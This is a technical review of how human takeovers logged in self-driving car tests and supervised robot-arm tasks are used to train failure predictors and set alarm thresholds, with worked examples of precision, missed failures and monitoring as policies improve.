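Self-driving test cars have run under full human supervision for years. A trained operator sits behind the wheel, watches the road and takes control when necessary. The car logs each takeover, which is usually called a disengagement because the automated system switches off. Researchers have used these logs to set alarm thresholds, train failure predictors and estimate how many takeovers prevented a crash.

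### What driving records contain

California requires companies that test self-driving cars there to report disengagements, and it publishes the records. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes active disengagements from passive ones. In an active disengagement, the only kind that records a person's judgment, the driver takes over although the car has detected no problem. In a passive one, the car detects a fault or a dangerous situation and hands control back.

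According to studies cited in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), people started about half of the disengagements in a sample of Waymo's reports from 2014 to 2016, but only 25% in a later Californian sample. The car can also start a disengagement itself, so a predictor trained on all of them learns partly to predict when the car's own fault detector will trigger.

Some manufacturers also don't report manual disengagements that they consider unnecessary, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), so the reported ones look better justified than takeovers in general. The "reaction time" in these reports doesn't help with late labels, because California counts it from the moment the car alerts the driver. It therefore doesn't measure how long a driver takes to notice an error that the car missed.

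### HG-DAgger: a threshold set by the driver

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, used takeovers to decide how much uncertainty is too much. Their policy is a group of neural networks that each output a steering angle and a speed. When the networks disagree, the car is probably in a situation that the training data cover poorly. Kelly and colleagues call the disagreement doubt and compute it as

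d = √(v_steer² + v_speed²),

where v_steer and v_speed are the variances of the networks' outputs. Each time the driver takes over, the system logs the current doubt. The threshold τ is the mean of the last quarter of the logged values. Earlier takeovers don't count because they corrected less-trained policies that were less like the final one.

If the last four takeovers happened at doubts of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the threshold is 0.4, and two of the four situations would not have set off an alarm. Because τ is a mean, it will usually be higher than the doubt at a good share of the takeovers used to compute it. The takeovers are also used only to set this threshold. If all the networks confidently agree on a bad action, no threshold will catch it.

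Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold τ in simulation, on a two-lane road with a parked car about every 30 meters. They started the final policy from states with doubt below τ and from states with doubt above it. They drew both groups from the same ranges of position, heading and speed so that the second would not be obviously more dangerous. The policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometer when it started below the threshold, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 departures when it started above.

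They also mapped doubt across the road in 40 random arrangements of parked cars. The learned threshold was close to the best possible one for separating free road from obstacles and the roadside. This is a slightly easier test than predicting failure, because a car can be on free road but already unable to stop in time.

The results show that drivers' takeovers can be used to set a sensible threshold, but not how well that threshold works as an alarm while a car is driving, which Kelly and colleagues left to future work. They did test the policy on a real car with simulated obstacles. It had no collisions or road departures, but they caution that the test was too short to be conclusive.

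### LaND: which actions lead to a takeover?

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) trained a network to predict takeovers from camera images and steering commands. A small wheeled robot drove along sidewalks while a person followed with a remote control. When the robot hit an obstacle or entered the street or a driveway, or was about to, the person took over and put it back on the sidewalk. The robot covered 17.4 km in six hours, and the person took over 1,926 times, or about once every 9 meters.

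The network takes the current image o_t and a sequence of H future steering commands. For each of the H steps, it outputs the probability of a disengagement, meaning that a person will have taken over by that step if the robot follows the commands. The records show whether a person took over after each frame, so there is no need to label a window of frames as failing.

Two changes to the training data made this work. First, half of the sequences in each training batch end in a disengagement, the same kind of balancing that Liu and colleagues later used. Second, sequences that a takeover cuts short are filled in. If the person takes over after three steps of an eight-step sequence, Kahn and colleagues fill the other five with random commands and label them all as disengaged. This lets the network learn from the last images before a takeover, which are the most useful.

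When driving, the robot considers thousands of possible command sequences and picks the one with the lowest cost,

Σ d̂_{t+h} + α‖a_{t+h} − g‖²,

summed over the H steps. Here d̂ is the predicted probability of a disengagement, a is the steering command, g is the desired heading, and α sets how much the heading matters. The robot carries out the first command and plans again. The test routes had no junctions, so Kahn and colleagues set α to zero and the robot did nothing but avoid disengagements.

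Kahn and colleagues' method drove a robot an average of 87.5 meters between disengagements on 2.3 km of new sidewalks. A policy trained by behavior cloning on the same data averaged 13.4 meters, and a reinforcement learning method averaged 2.0. The reinforcement learning method received a reward of −1 for each disengagement, as RLIF later did. Its poor result is weak evidence about that penalty, because Kahn and colleagues had no source code for the method and had to rebuild it from other implementations. It also learned from a fixed set of data, while RLIF kept collecting data with the policy it was training.

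In another test, the robot drove 1.3 km of sidewalk it had not seen before, trained further on the data from that drive, and then drove the same route again. The average distance between disengagements rose from 101.2 to 218.3 meters, so the number of disengagements fell from about 13 to about 6.

Sidewalks suit this method. The person took over for three fairly clear reasons, so the labels are closer to actual failures than those from an operator who steps in when progress stalls. The robot also averaged only 0.8 meters per second, so it moved 1.6 meters during a 2-second reaction delay. Kahn and colleagues measured only how far the robot drove, so their results don't show how many false alarms the network would give if it were used to call a person.

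### Predicting disengagements in a test fleet

Christopher Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and BMW built an alarm that predicts disengagements. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020) used the car's motion and a count of its detections. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2020) added camera images, and *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2021) added the car's planned paths. The fullest account is Kuhn's doctoral thesis, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022).

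The data came from six months of BMW test drives on city streets and highways near Munich. Kuhn used the ten seconds before each of 2,549 disengagements as examples of failure, and an equal number of random ten-second stretches of uninterrupted driving as examples of success. For the planned paths he needed another month of recordings, which gave 2,624 disengagements. He trained separate networks to classify three-second samples from each kind of data, and a final version combined their outputs.

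| Input | What the predictor reads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, turning rate | 78.8% |
| Planned paths | 30 successive plans, each covering the next three seconds | 79.6% |
| Camera | Changes between four images taken a second apart | 85.1% |
| All three | The outputs of the other predictors | 89.1% |

These averages cover the last seven seconds before a disengagement and equally long stretches of normal driving. The detailed results in the thesis are slightly lower for motion (78.2%) and the camera (83.6%). Seven seconds ahead, the motion predictor was still right more than 75% of the time, and the camera predictor correctly predicted over 82% of disengagements. The combined predictor correctly predicted over 86%, with a false-positive rate below 15%. The motion predictor improved noticeably in the last three seconds,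 when cars tended to slow down.

A car's planned paths can reveal a problem before its motion does. If the car can't determine how to pass an obstacle, its plan may switch from left to right and back again while it is still driving straight ahead.

Predictors trained on disengagements did much better than two methods that don't use them. The camera predictor reached an AUROC of 0.917 and the motion predictor 0.846. A method based on disagreement among several steering networks, much like HG-DAgger's doubt, reached 0.635. Comparing the car's steering with that of a separate network gave 0.578, barely better than chance, although Kuhn notes that the developers of this method had used it to predict a Tesla's disengagements five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy. As in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the test favored the new predictors, because it scored every method on the kind of event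 that only they had trained on. The gap is still wide, and the Tesla result suggests that accuracy figures from one fleet may not hold for another.

Choosing normal driving at random made the test easier, because random stretches include a lot of fast, uneventful driving, while the cars were on average much slower before disengagements. Kuhn found that the motion predictor relied on this difference in speed. It tended to raise false alarms when the car was driving slowly without trouble and to miss disengagements at higher speeds. A fairer test would match each disengagement with normal driving at a similar speed and on a similar kind of road, such as another car making the same left turn without help.

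Because the test used equal numbers of disengagements and normal stretches, it also understates how often the alarm would be wrong in ordinary use. The predictor caught 86% of disengagements and raised false alarms on 15% of normal stretches, so about 85% of alarms in the test would be correct. Now suppose a car has one disengagement per hour and the predictor checks every ten seconds. The hour's 359 normal stretches would produce about 54 false alarms, so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms would be correct.

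The headline of a TUM press release, *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, presents a result about disengagements as one about critical situations. Kuhn's thesis is more careful. It counts both manual and automatic disengagements as failures, but acknowledges that not all of them would have led to a crash.

### Replaying the drive without the takeover

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, used simulation to find out which disengagements had prevented a collision. They analyzed 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel. The simulation had four steps:

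1. Start a simulated car with the position, speed and acceleration of the real car just before the takeover, and let the driving software respond to the recorded sensor data.
2. Check whether the simulated car's path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user.
3. If it does, replace the recorded path of that road user with one from a model of how people avoid collisions, including how quickly they react and how hard they can brake or swerve.
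4. Check again for contact, and estimate how severe it would be.

The third step prevents false collisions. Suppose a car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind doesn't have to brake. If the simulated car slows down while the car behind follows its recorded path, the two will collide, although a real driver would probably have braked.

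Schwall and colleagues simulated each disengagement with the software version that the car had been using at the time. Newer software had already been improved using the same disengagements, so it would have made the 2019 cars look safer than they were. For the same reason, a simulated label for a robot arm applies only to the policy that was running, so a retrained policy needs new simulations.

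In simulation, 27 disengagements led to contact. These were less than 0.1% of the total, which implies that there were more than 27,000 disengagements. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes earlier simulations by Google and Waymo, which suggested that about one in five reported manual disengagements would have ended in a collision.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. Schwall and colleagues included every time the automated mode switched off, and they note that only a tiny fraction of those were for safety reasons. California's reporting rules cover a narrower set of safety-relevant disengagements. Anyone training a failure predictor on takeovers also has to choose which ones to include. Most of the examples may have nothing to do with danger if every takeover is included, but using only simulated collisions leaves just 27 examples from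 6.1 million miles.

The simulated outcomes also depend on assumptions about other people. In one case, a car was coming toward the Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane late at night. The simulated Waymo car braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph because Schwall and colleagues assumed that its driver was too impaired or tired to react. If that driver had swerved, there might have been no collision. The models allow only one response to each situation, and Schwall and colleagues suggest that including a range of possible responses, with probabilities, could improve them. They also warn that the simulation could have missed a crash that a distracted driver would have caused.

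Waymo can check part of the simulation on a test track. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) gives the example of confirming that simulated hard braking matches the real car's. Braking tests can't confirm how other drivers would have reacted, and outsiders can't easily check the simulated reactions because Waymo's behavior models are proprietary.

Another approach sorts takeovers by cause. *DRARL* (2025) compares what other road users did before a disengagement with 1,000 futures sampled from a generative model. If a pedestrian expected to yield suddenly speeds up, for example, the system can attribute the disengagement to that unusual behavior. It correctly recognized 92.5% of 2,400 frames from casual disengagements and 94.7% of 600 frames from disengagements that were not the policy's fault. These figures don't measure how often it would dismiss a takeover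 that was needed.

Sorting takeovers by cause seems to help training. In one test scenario, a driving policy trained with the identified causes had no collisions and passed in 82% of runs. A policy trained with randomly assigned causes collided in 12% of runs and passed in 49%. In a second scenario, the collision rates were 6% with identified causes and 35% with random ones.

A fleet that no longer has operators stops producing takeover records. Waymo's cars drove 65,000 miles in driverless mode in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020, with nobody available to take over. Remote supervision could provide new records, but their usefulness depends on who or what was driving. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) studies the company Vay, where a safety driver in the car can override a person who is driving it remotely. Those disengagements show human errors, so they can't be used to train a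 predictor of a learned policy's failures.

### Why a jammed part is harder to replay

Replaying a takeover would be harder on the insertion arm in most ways, though it would not require a model of other drivers. On the road, other cars often move much as they would have without the takeover, so their recorded paths are a reasonable first guess at what they would have done. On the arm, the operator moves the part itself, so its recorded path can't be used as a first guess in the same way.

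Simulating a robot arm also requires modeling contact. A driving simulation can stop when two vehicles touch, because a collision is the failure it is meant to detect, but inserting a part involves contact even when it goes well. Whether a tipped part slips into the hole or stays jammed can depend on friction, a fraction of a degree of tilt and how firmly the gripper is holding it. The camera images and joint positions in the arm's log may not be precise enough to recover any of these. The simulator would also have to produce realistic camera images, because the policy uses them to choose each action. The simulation might have to run until the task's time limit instead of for a few seconds.

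One response is to simulate the same takeover many times with different plausible values for friction, tilt and grip. If the part stays jammed in 60 of 100 simulations, the takeover gets a failure label of 0.6. But if a small change in the assumed friction moves the count from 20 to 90, the label mostly reflects the assumption, and someone has to measure the friction before the label is used.

With a robot arm, unlike a car on a public road, someone can put the part back as close as possible to its jammed position and let the real arm continue without help. If the arm fails in 12 of 20 attempts, the failure rate is probably between 36% and 81%. This method takes a lot of work for a rough estimate, and it deliberately allows failures that the operator stepped in to prevent, so it makes most sense for a small sample of takeovers with parts that are cheap to replace.

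## What happens to the labels as the policy improves and people watch less?

Retraining a policy on takeovers is meant to make later takeovers unnecessary. When it works, each deployment round adds fewer takeovers to the log, and the older ones show errors that the retrained policy may no longer make. Once the robot seems reliable enough to run without constant supervision, some of its failures happen when no one is watching, so the log contains no takeover for them.

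### Fewer takeovers, and more false alarms for each real one

Suppose the insertion arm attempts 1,000 insertions in each of three rounds, and the share that need a takeover falls from 20% to 5% to 1%. Assume the operator always judges correctly. The failure predictor raises an alarm in 90% of the insertions that need a takeover and in 5% of the others.

| Runs that need a takeover | New examples | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
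|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 5% | 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

The predictor is equally good in every row. Precision falls because false alarms come from good runs, which hardly change in number, while failures become rare. To bring precision back to 82% in the last row, the predictor could raise only 2 false alarms in 990 good runs, a rate of 0.2% instead of 5%. It would also have only a twentieth as many new takeovers to learn from.

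The operator's workload does fall, from 220 alarms per round to about 59, but about 50 of those 59 are false.

Ten takeovers can't show much variety in failures either. If insertions fail for five equally common reasons, 200 takeovers include about 40 examples of each, while 10 include about 2.

The amount of each failure recorded in the log also matters. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), monitors for two real-robot tasks learned from at most 11 and 14 failures and reached AUROCs of only 0.70 and 0.60. To test whether having so few failures explained these scores, the researchers cut a simulated dataset to the same size, and monitors trained on it still reached median AUROCs of 0.86 to 1.00. The simulated failures ran to the time limit, so about 65% of their frames came after the failure began. On the real robot, an operator stopped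 failing attempts early, which left about two seconds of failure, or 9 to 14% of the frames. The simulation also used a different policy, which may explain part of the difference, but the comparison suggests that prompt takeovers, which keep the robot safe, leave less to learn from in each example.

### What balanced sampling can and cannot repair

Balanced sampling, such as drawing half of each training batch from runs with takeovers, keeps a network from labeling every run normal. But it doesn't add any new takeovers. In the 1% round, each of the ten takeovers then appears in training 99 times as often as each good run, and the network can easily memorize accidental details, like the lighting on a particular day.

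Balancing also inflates the scores, as it did in the 2023 runtime monitor. If the network gives accurate probabilities on half-and-half batches, its score s corresponds to a real probability p through

p/(1 − p) = s/(1 − s) × r/(1 − r),

where r is the true takeover rate. A score of 0.9 means a 69% chance of a takeover in the first round, 32% in the second and 8% in the third.

For the 5% threshold in the earlier example, the matching score is 0.17 in the first round, 0.50 in the second and 0.84 in the third. A fixed threshold of 0.6 would be too high in the first two rounds and too low in the third. This correction is easy for anyone who knows the current takeover rate, but it only moves the threshold, so it can't raise precision without losing some recall.

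### Old takeovers and a new policy

A takeover shows what the policy was doing at the time, before any later retraining. Suppose the arm used to approach the hole at a bad angle and tip the part, and retraining taught it to straighten up first. If the new policy never reaches those angles, the old takeovers do little harm. If it reaches them and then corrects itself, a predictor trained on the old takeovers will raise false alarms. The new policy may also make errors that don't appear in the old takeovers, such as lowering the part too soon after straightening.

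In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) measured how such changes affect a monitor's performance, using 434 recorded runs of real robot arms controlled by four vision-language-action models. They set up each monitor on 15 runs of one task, then switched to a different task or policy version without giving the monitor any signal of the switch. A monitor that was never updated had an average AUROC of 0.62 before the switch and 0.54 after it. Nearly all the switches changed the task along with the policy, so the drop doesn't show how much AUROC would fall if a policy were retrained on the same task.

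After every run, their own monitor uses the outcome to adjust only the last layer of its network. It scored 0.66 after the switch. In the first ten runs it did no better than the unchanged monitor, but by runs 21 to 30 it scored 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the unchanged monitor.

Discarding the old data did not work as well. In comparisons that Jadhav and colleagues label exploratory, a monitor rebuilt from scratch at the exact moment of the switch scored 0.61, and one retrained at regular intervals on all past runs scored 0.63. Their monitor starts from the original last layer, which helps while there are few new outcomes. Making it forget old runs faster changed almost nothing. Before the switch, however, their monitor scored 0.56 against 0.62 for the unchanged one, so adapting lowered the score when there was nothing to adapt to.

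### Sirius-Fleet: recent takeovers and a moving threshold

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the 2023 runtime monitor to many tasks in a system named Sirius-Fleet. One world model, trained once and then frozen, predicts future latent states for every task. Each task has its own failure classifier and novelty detector to evaluate those states.

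The classifier trains only on takeovers from the latest round, so it learns the current policy's errors and what operators currently consider risky. The novelty detector uses data from all rounds, because a situation the robot has already encountered remains familiar. It groups recorded states into clusters and flags a new state if it is too far from the nearest cluster center.

The distance limit depends on how much help the task has needed. It is set so that θ percent of the states in a validation set fall within it, and the paper gives

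θ = 95.2 − 17.7 e^(−3.2 p_H),

where p_H is the human intervention ratio. According to the text, the limit should loosen as the robot improves, but the printed formula tightens it. The accompanying graph plots θ against 1 − p_H, the robot's autonomous share. Using that share in the formula gives the intended behavior:

| Human intervention ratio | θ from the printed formula | θ using the autonomous share |
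|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94.5 | 77.5 |
| 50% | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| 20% | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| 1% | 78.1 | 94.5 |

Even the corrected formula barely changes the limit as failures become rare. When the intervention ratio falls from 20% to 1%, the share of validation states outside the limit falls only from 6.2% to 5.5%. If new states resemble those in the validation set, the number of false alarms would stay nearly the same while the need for help fell by 95%.

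The intervention ratio also depends on the monitor. After the first round, people step in only when the monitor alerts them, so a missed failure lowers the ratio. The lower ratio makes the robot look more capable and loosens the limit, which makes another miss more likely.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius-Fleet on 12 simulated kitchen tasks and 10 real tabletop tasks, with full supervision in the first round only.

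| Success rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, robot alone | 27.2% | 35.6% | 40.3% |
| Simulation, robot and operator | – | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Real robot alone | 25.0% | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| Real robot and operator | – | 92.5% | 96.3% |

Team success passed 95% in both settings only in the third round. On five simulated tasks, Sirius-Fleet also did better than three earlier monitors with fixed thresholds. But the researchers didn't test the moving threshold or the latest-round training separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

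These policies also fail too often to show what happens when failures are rare. Even the best one failed in 28.5% of real runs, more than the insertion arm did in its first round. Each round had 60 real runs per task, so a policy that fails that often produces about 17 failures per task. A policy that failed 1% of the time would produce fewer than one on average, and a classifier trained only on the latest round would have almost no failures to learn from. Keeping older takeovers at a reduced weight would probably work better when failures are that rare.

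### Failures that raise no alarm

Suppose the operator of the insertion arm now works elsewhere and comes only when the predictor raises an alarm. In the 5% round, the predictor raises an alarm in 45 of the 50 failing runs, and the other 5 fail unnoticed. If the takeover flag is the only source of labels, those 5 runs are labeled normal in the next round's training data. Every takeover in the log also follows an alarm, so the predictor's recall appears to be 100%. It would still appear to be 100% if the predictor had caught only 5 failures and missed 45.

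More rounds can make this worse, because the next predictor learns from the missed failures as examples of normal work. A novelty detector can help by calling the operator to a failure that the classifier doesn't recognize, and the takeover then becomes a label for the classifier. It can't catch failures that look familiar, such as a part that is only slightly tipped.

The same difficulty arises in software testing. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) studies rules for deciding which changes to a language-model system can be released without a live experiment. Changes that skip the experiment can't be used to check whether the rule's guarantee holds, so the paper proposes running the experiment on a random fraction of them anyway.

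### Watching some runs at random

For the arm, an operator would watch a random tenth of the runs from start to finish. Because these runs are chosen at random, their takeovers would also include failures that the predictor would miss.

As the policy improves, the operator has to watch more runs to find each of those misses. In the 20% round, 20 of the 780 runs without an alarm fail, so the operator has to watch about 39 of them to find one missed failure. In the 5% round it takes about 180, and in the 1% round about 940. If the operator watched a tenth of the runs without an alarm in the 5% round, they would have only a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the 5 missed failures.

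*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), which is not about robots, uses random audits as a baseline for methods that need fewer checks because they use confidence thresholds to choose what to check. To guarantee an error rate of at most α with random audits, a person has to check each decision with probability 1 − α, or 99% of decisions for a 1% limit. A robot could likewise use thresholds, calling the operator more often when the predictor's failure score is just below the alarm threshold. Every run would still need some chance of being watched, because the predictor may give very low scores to the worst failures it misses.

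Another option is to let the robot run without help and test several monitors on the same recordings. *MoE-DAgger* (2026) does this with 100 runs of an initial policy on two tasks, and 65 of the runs failed. Since nobody intervened, the recordings show which failures each monitor would have missed. But they apply only to that initial policy, so after retraining, someone would have to collect new recordings and accept new failures.

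### Using the outcome of each run

Recording whether each run succeeded makes missed failures easier to find, and it complements the takeover labels on rescued runs. With these records, an annotator in the 5% round has to watch 5 videos instead of about 900 to find when each missed failure began.

Jadhav and colleagues also use outcomes to adjust the alarm threshold τ. After each successful run, they update it by

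τ ← τ + 0.05 (A − 0.1),

where A is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 if not. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005, so the two balance when a tenth of successful runs have an alarm. Failed runs don't count, because an alarm during a failure is correct. When the researchers updated the threshold after failures too, correct alarms pushed it up, and the share of failing runs it flagged dropped from 94% to 29%.

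Their alarms never interrupted a run, so the robot reached every outcome without help. On a supervised robot, a rescued run may end in success, and this rule would count the alarm that led to the rescue as false, so it would have to skip such runs. The rule also controls the false-alarm rate, not precision. In the insertion arm's 1% round, a false-alarm rate of 10% would mean 99 false alarms for at most 10 correct ones.

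### Asking the operator about each alarm

*Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020) describes a system that learns to tell the robot's actions from an expert's. When the actions have looked unlike an expert's for about β steps in a row, the system stops the robot and asks the operator whether it would have failed. It then uses the operator's answers to adjust this alarm.

- If the operator says yes, they correct the robot and β stays the same.
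- If they say no, β rises by 1, which makes alarms rarer.
- If they have to stop a failing robot that raised no alarm, β falls by 3.

Over time, β settles where there are three false alarms for every miss, so it adapts to a falling failure rate without anyone measuring that rate. If a round has 50 false alarms and one miss, β rises until false alarms are much rarer, but the alarms also come later and miss more failures.

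Adjusting β this way works only if someone is watching for misses. If the operator checks the robot only when the alarm sounds, nothing lowers β. In the experiments, β started at 20 and a run of the pushing task lasted 70 steps, so 50 false alarms with no reported misses would raise β to 70 and silence the alarm completely.

To test the predictions, Ablett and colleagues let saved versions of the policy run for 200 simulated episodes without help. The predictions were better than chance in most cases but didn't consistently improve as the system collected more data.

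The operator's verdict is also a guess about what would have happened without the takeover. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), the robot sometimes recovered without help after an alarm. A classifier trained to recognize these cases reached an AUROC of 0.83 on one task and 0.73 on another. It was close to chance on two other tasks, and also when trained on one task and tested on another. The figures are rough because the labels came from a single continuation of each run, but they suggest that verdicts from one task can't replace an operator's judgment on another.

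*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to several robots that share operators. A robot joins a queue for help when its detector raises an alarm. The detector measures how much the current run differs from the closest human demonstration, and sets its alarm threshold from successful runs. It needs no examples of failure, and a better policy produces more successful runs for setting the threshold.

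The threshold is the 1 − δ percentile of the scores of successful runs, and δ changes after misses and false alarms. Yu and colleagues describe lowering δ after a miss, but this direction appears to be reversed, because a lower δ would raise the threshold and make further misses more likely. They don't explain how operators learn of misses during deployment, but their tests count a run as failed if it exceeds a time limit, which doesn't require anyone to watch.

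ARMADA's reported accuracy of nearly 95% is the average of two rates: the share of failures with an alarm and the share of successes without one. Like AUROC, this average doesn't depend on how rare failures are. When the robot poured marbles into a bowl, the detector caught 97.8% of failures and raised false alarms in 8.7% of successful runs. At those rates, if only one run in a hundred failed, about one alarm in ten would be correct.

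### Evidence from policies that rarely fail

Most tests use policies that need a lot of help. Sa and colleagues' sandwich station averaged about 2.5 takeovers per run. The simulated policies that Jadhav and colleagues tested failed in 12 to 26% of runs under normal conditions. The gate in *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) needs no retraining as the policy changes, but the team chose simulated tasks on which the policy both succeeded and failed fairly often.

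The evaluation in *RESCUE* comes closest to the case where failures are rare. For the two strong policies it tested, none of the real monitors was clearly better than never intervening. In five of the eight monitor-response combinations, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on the test runs. *RESCUE* cautions that this isn't a general argument against intervening.

Such a result is unsurprising when precision is low and the response can do harm. In the 1% round, the insertion arm's predictor interrupts 9 failing runs and 49.5 good ones. If an automatic reset sometimes spoils a good run, it must be at least 5.5 times as likely to save a failing run as to spoil a good one, or it causes more failures than it prevents. In the 20% round, it could be more likely to spoil a good run than to save a failing one and still prevent more failures than it causes. A person who only looks at the robot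 before deciding whether to intervene does less harm, but 49.5 unnecessary checks still take time.

### Causing failures on purpose

When natural failures are rare, engineers can create more by making the task harder. On one set of simulated tasks, Jadhav and colleagues raised the failure rate from 12% to 27% by dimming the light, and to 53% by darkening the objects as well. *ROBOGATE* (2026) searches for conditions in which a policy succeeds half the time. Under those conditions, 1,000 runs would produce about 500 failures, compared with 10 at a 1% failure rate. *SAFECAST* (2026) includes such changes when training a failure detector.

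A predictor trained on failures in dim light may learn to raise an alarm whenever the light is dim. Conditions with an even mix of successes and failures reduce this risk, because the successful runs are just as dark as the failed ones and the predictor has to use some other difference. But failures caused by dim light may not resemble the ones that remain in normal light. The artificial failure rate also makes the scores too high for ordinary use, so the alarm threshold still has to be set using ordinary runs.

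## Do these predictors recognize kinds of failure that no one has corrected before?

Retraining a policy on takeovers tends to remove the errors that people have corrected, so the remaining failures often barely appear in the log. How well a predictor predicts these failures depends on how they differ from the recorded ones.

If a part on the insertion arm tips in a new direction and jams against the rim, that is a new instance of a known failure, because the log already contains many tipped parts. If a part goes in straight but a metal chip in the hole stops it halfway, and the arm keeps pushing, that is a new kind of failure on a known task, provided no operator has ever taken over for it. Screwing caps onto bottles with the same arm would be a new task. It might bring new kinds of failure, but it might also repeat old ones, since a cap can slip out of the gripper just as a part can.

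The tests described so far mostly measure how well takeover-trained predictors handle new instances of familiar kinds of failure. For example, ValueFormer's test runs and Kuhn's test disengagements came from the same collections as their training data.

### Why a blocked part can look normal

A classifier learns whatever separates the frames before past takeovers from normal frames. Suppose every takeover in the log involved a tipped part, and the classifier estimates the chance of a takeover as

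p = σ(2θ − 6),

where θ is the part's tilt in degrees and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A part tilted by 5 degrees gets a score of 98%, and a straight one gets 0.2%. The part blocked by the chip is straight, so it also gets 0.2%, however long the arm pushes on it. More takeovers for tipped parts would only make the classifier more certain.

A real network uses many more features, and some of them may carry over to new kinds of failure. A jammed part and a blocked part both stop moving down and raise the contact force. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers tend to follow stalled progress, so the moments before very different takeovers may all show a stall. A classifier that relies on the stall would catch the blocked part too. But if tilt alone separates the two classes, training does not force the classifier to use the stall.

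### Removing one kind of failure from training

An experiment could measure how well a predictor recognizes a kind of failure that was missing from its training data. Suppose the log has 200 takeovers, 40 for each of five kinds of failure, one of which is tipped parts. The engineers set aside 20 of the tipped-part takeovers as a test set. They train one predictor on the 160 takeovers for the other four kinds, and a second on 140 of those plus the remaining 20 for tipped parts. They set both thresholds to give false alarms in 5% of good runs, then compare how many of the 20 test failures each predictor catches and how long after the error. If the second catches 18 and the first catches 6, the difference comes from the missing kind, because both training sets are the same size. Repeating this for each kind would show which failures a predictor can recognize without training on them.

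Engineers have to remove every run that contains the kind of failure being tested from the training data. If they only delete the takeover labels, the frames of a tipping part stay in the data as normal ones, and the predictor learns to treat tipping as harmless. They also have to decide what counts as a separate kind of failure. Counting "tips left" and "tips right" as two kinds would make the test too easy.

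None of the studies discussed here tested this with takeover labels. The nearest evidence comes from predictors that learn from the outcomes of runs and from monitors that need no examples of failure.

### SAFE on unseen tasks

*SAFE* tests its detector on whole tasks left out of training. In simulation, these were three of ten tasks on one benchmark and one of four on the other. A small network computes a failure score from the numbers in the final layer of a vision-language-action policy, just before the policy turns them into actions. The results below are AUROCs for the simpler of SAFE's two networks, averaged over three random choices of the unseen tasks.

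| Policy and benchmark | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.727 | 0.735 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.901 | 0.804 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.735 | 0.733 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| Average | 0.814 | 0.780 |

The average score of the other network, an LSTM, fell from 0.823 to 0.770. Both drops are small, but an unseen task doesn't necessarily involve an unseen kind of failure. When π0-FAST fails on LIBERO, it mostly fails in the same way whatever the task, with unstable actions that swing the arm into odd positions and out of the camera's view. SAFE could learn to recognize this failure on seven tasks and then detect it on the other three.

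However, shared failures can't be the whole explanation. In plots of the policies' internal features, failed runs of π0-FAST gather in one region, yet π0-FAST had the largest drop. Failed runs of OpenVLA are scattered, and it had no drop.

SAFE did much worse on a real robot arm with 13 tasks that were more varied. No method exceeded an AUROC of 0.64 on the unseen tasks. The suggested reason is that these failures had little in common. If so, new kinds of failure may be hard to detect.

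The alarm threshold is also less reliable on unseen tasks, because SAFE sets it from successful runs on seen tasks, and scores from unseen tasks may not follow the same distribution. In three of five sets of experiments, the false-alarm rate on unseen tasks exceeded the chosen level.

### Sparse internal features

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* also uses a policy's internals, but first converts them into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. It labels some of these features with simple facts, such as "the gripper will close next," and its monitor learns how the labeled features behave in failing runs.

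For OpenVLA, the test runs included new starting positions on nine tasks seen in training and a tenth task that was not. The main monitor's AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 on three sets of tasks. Each figure combines seen and unseen tasks, so it can't be used to calculate a drop on unseen tasks and compare it with SAFE's.

The real robot had to stack two cups inside a third. The best monitor raised an alarm in all six attempts where the second cup went wrong, but it missed all four where the first cup did. Although the monitor for each attempt had trained on all the other attempts, including failures on the first cup, those failed attempts ended before they reached any state that the monitor had learned to recognize. Four attempts are very few, but the misses are what one would expect from a predictor with no useful examples of a kind of failure.

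### Monitors that learn only from success

A monitor trained only on successful runs has no examples of failure, so every kind of failure is equally new to it, whether or not anyone has corrected that kind before. Such monitors miss different kinds of failure than predictors trained on takeovers do.

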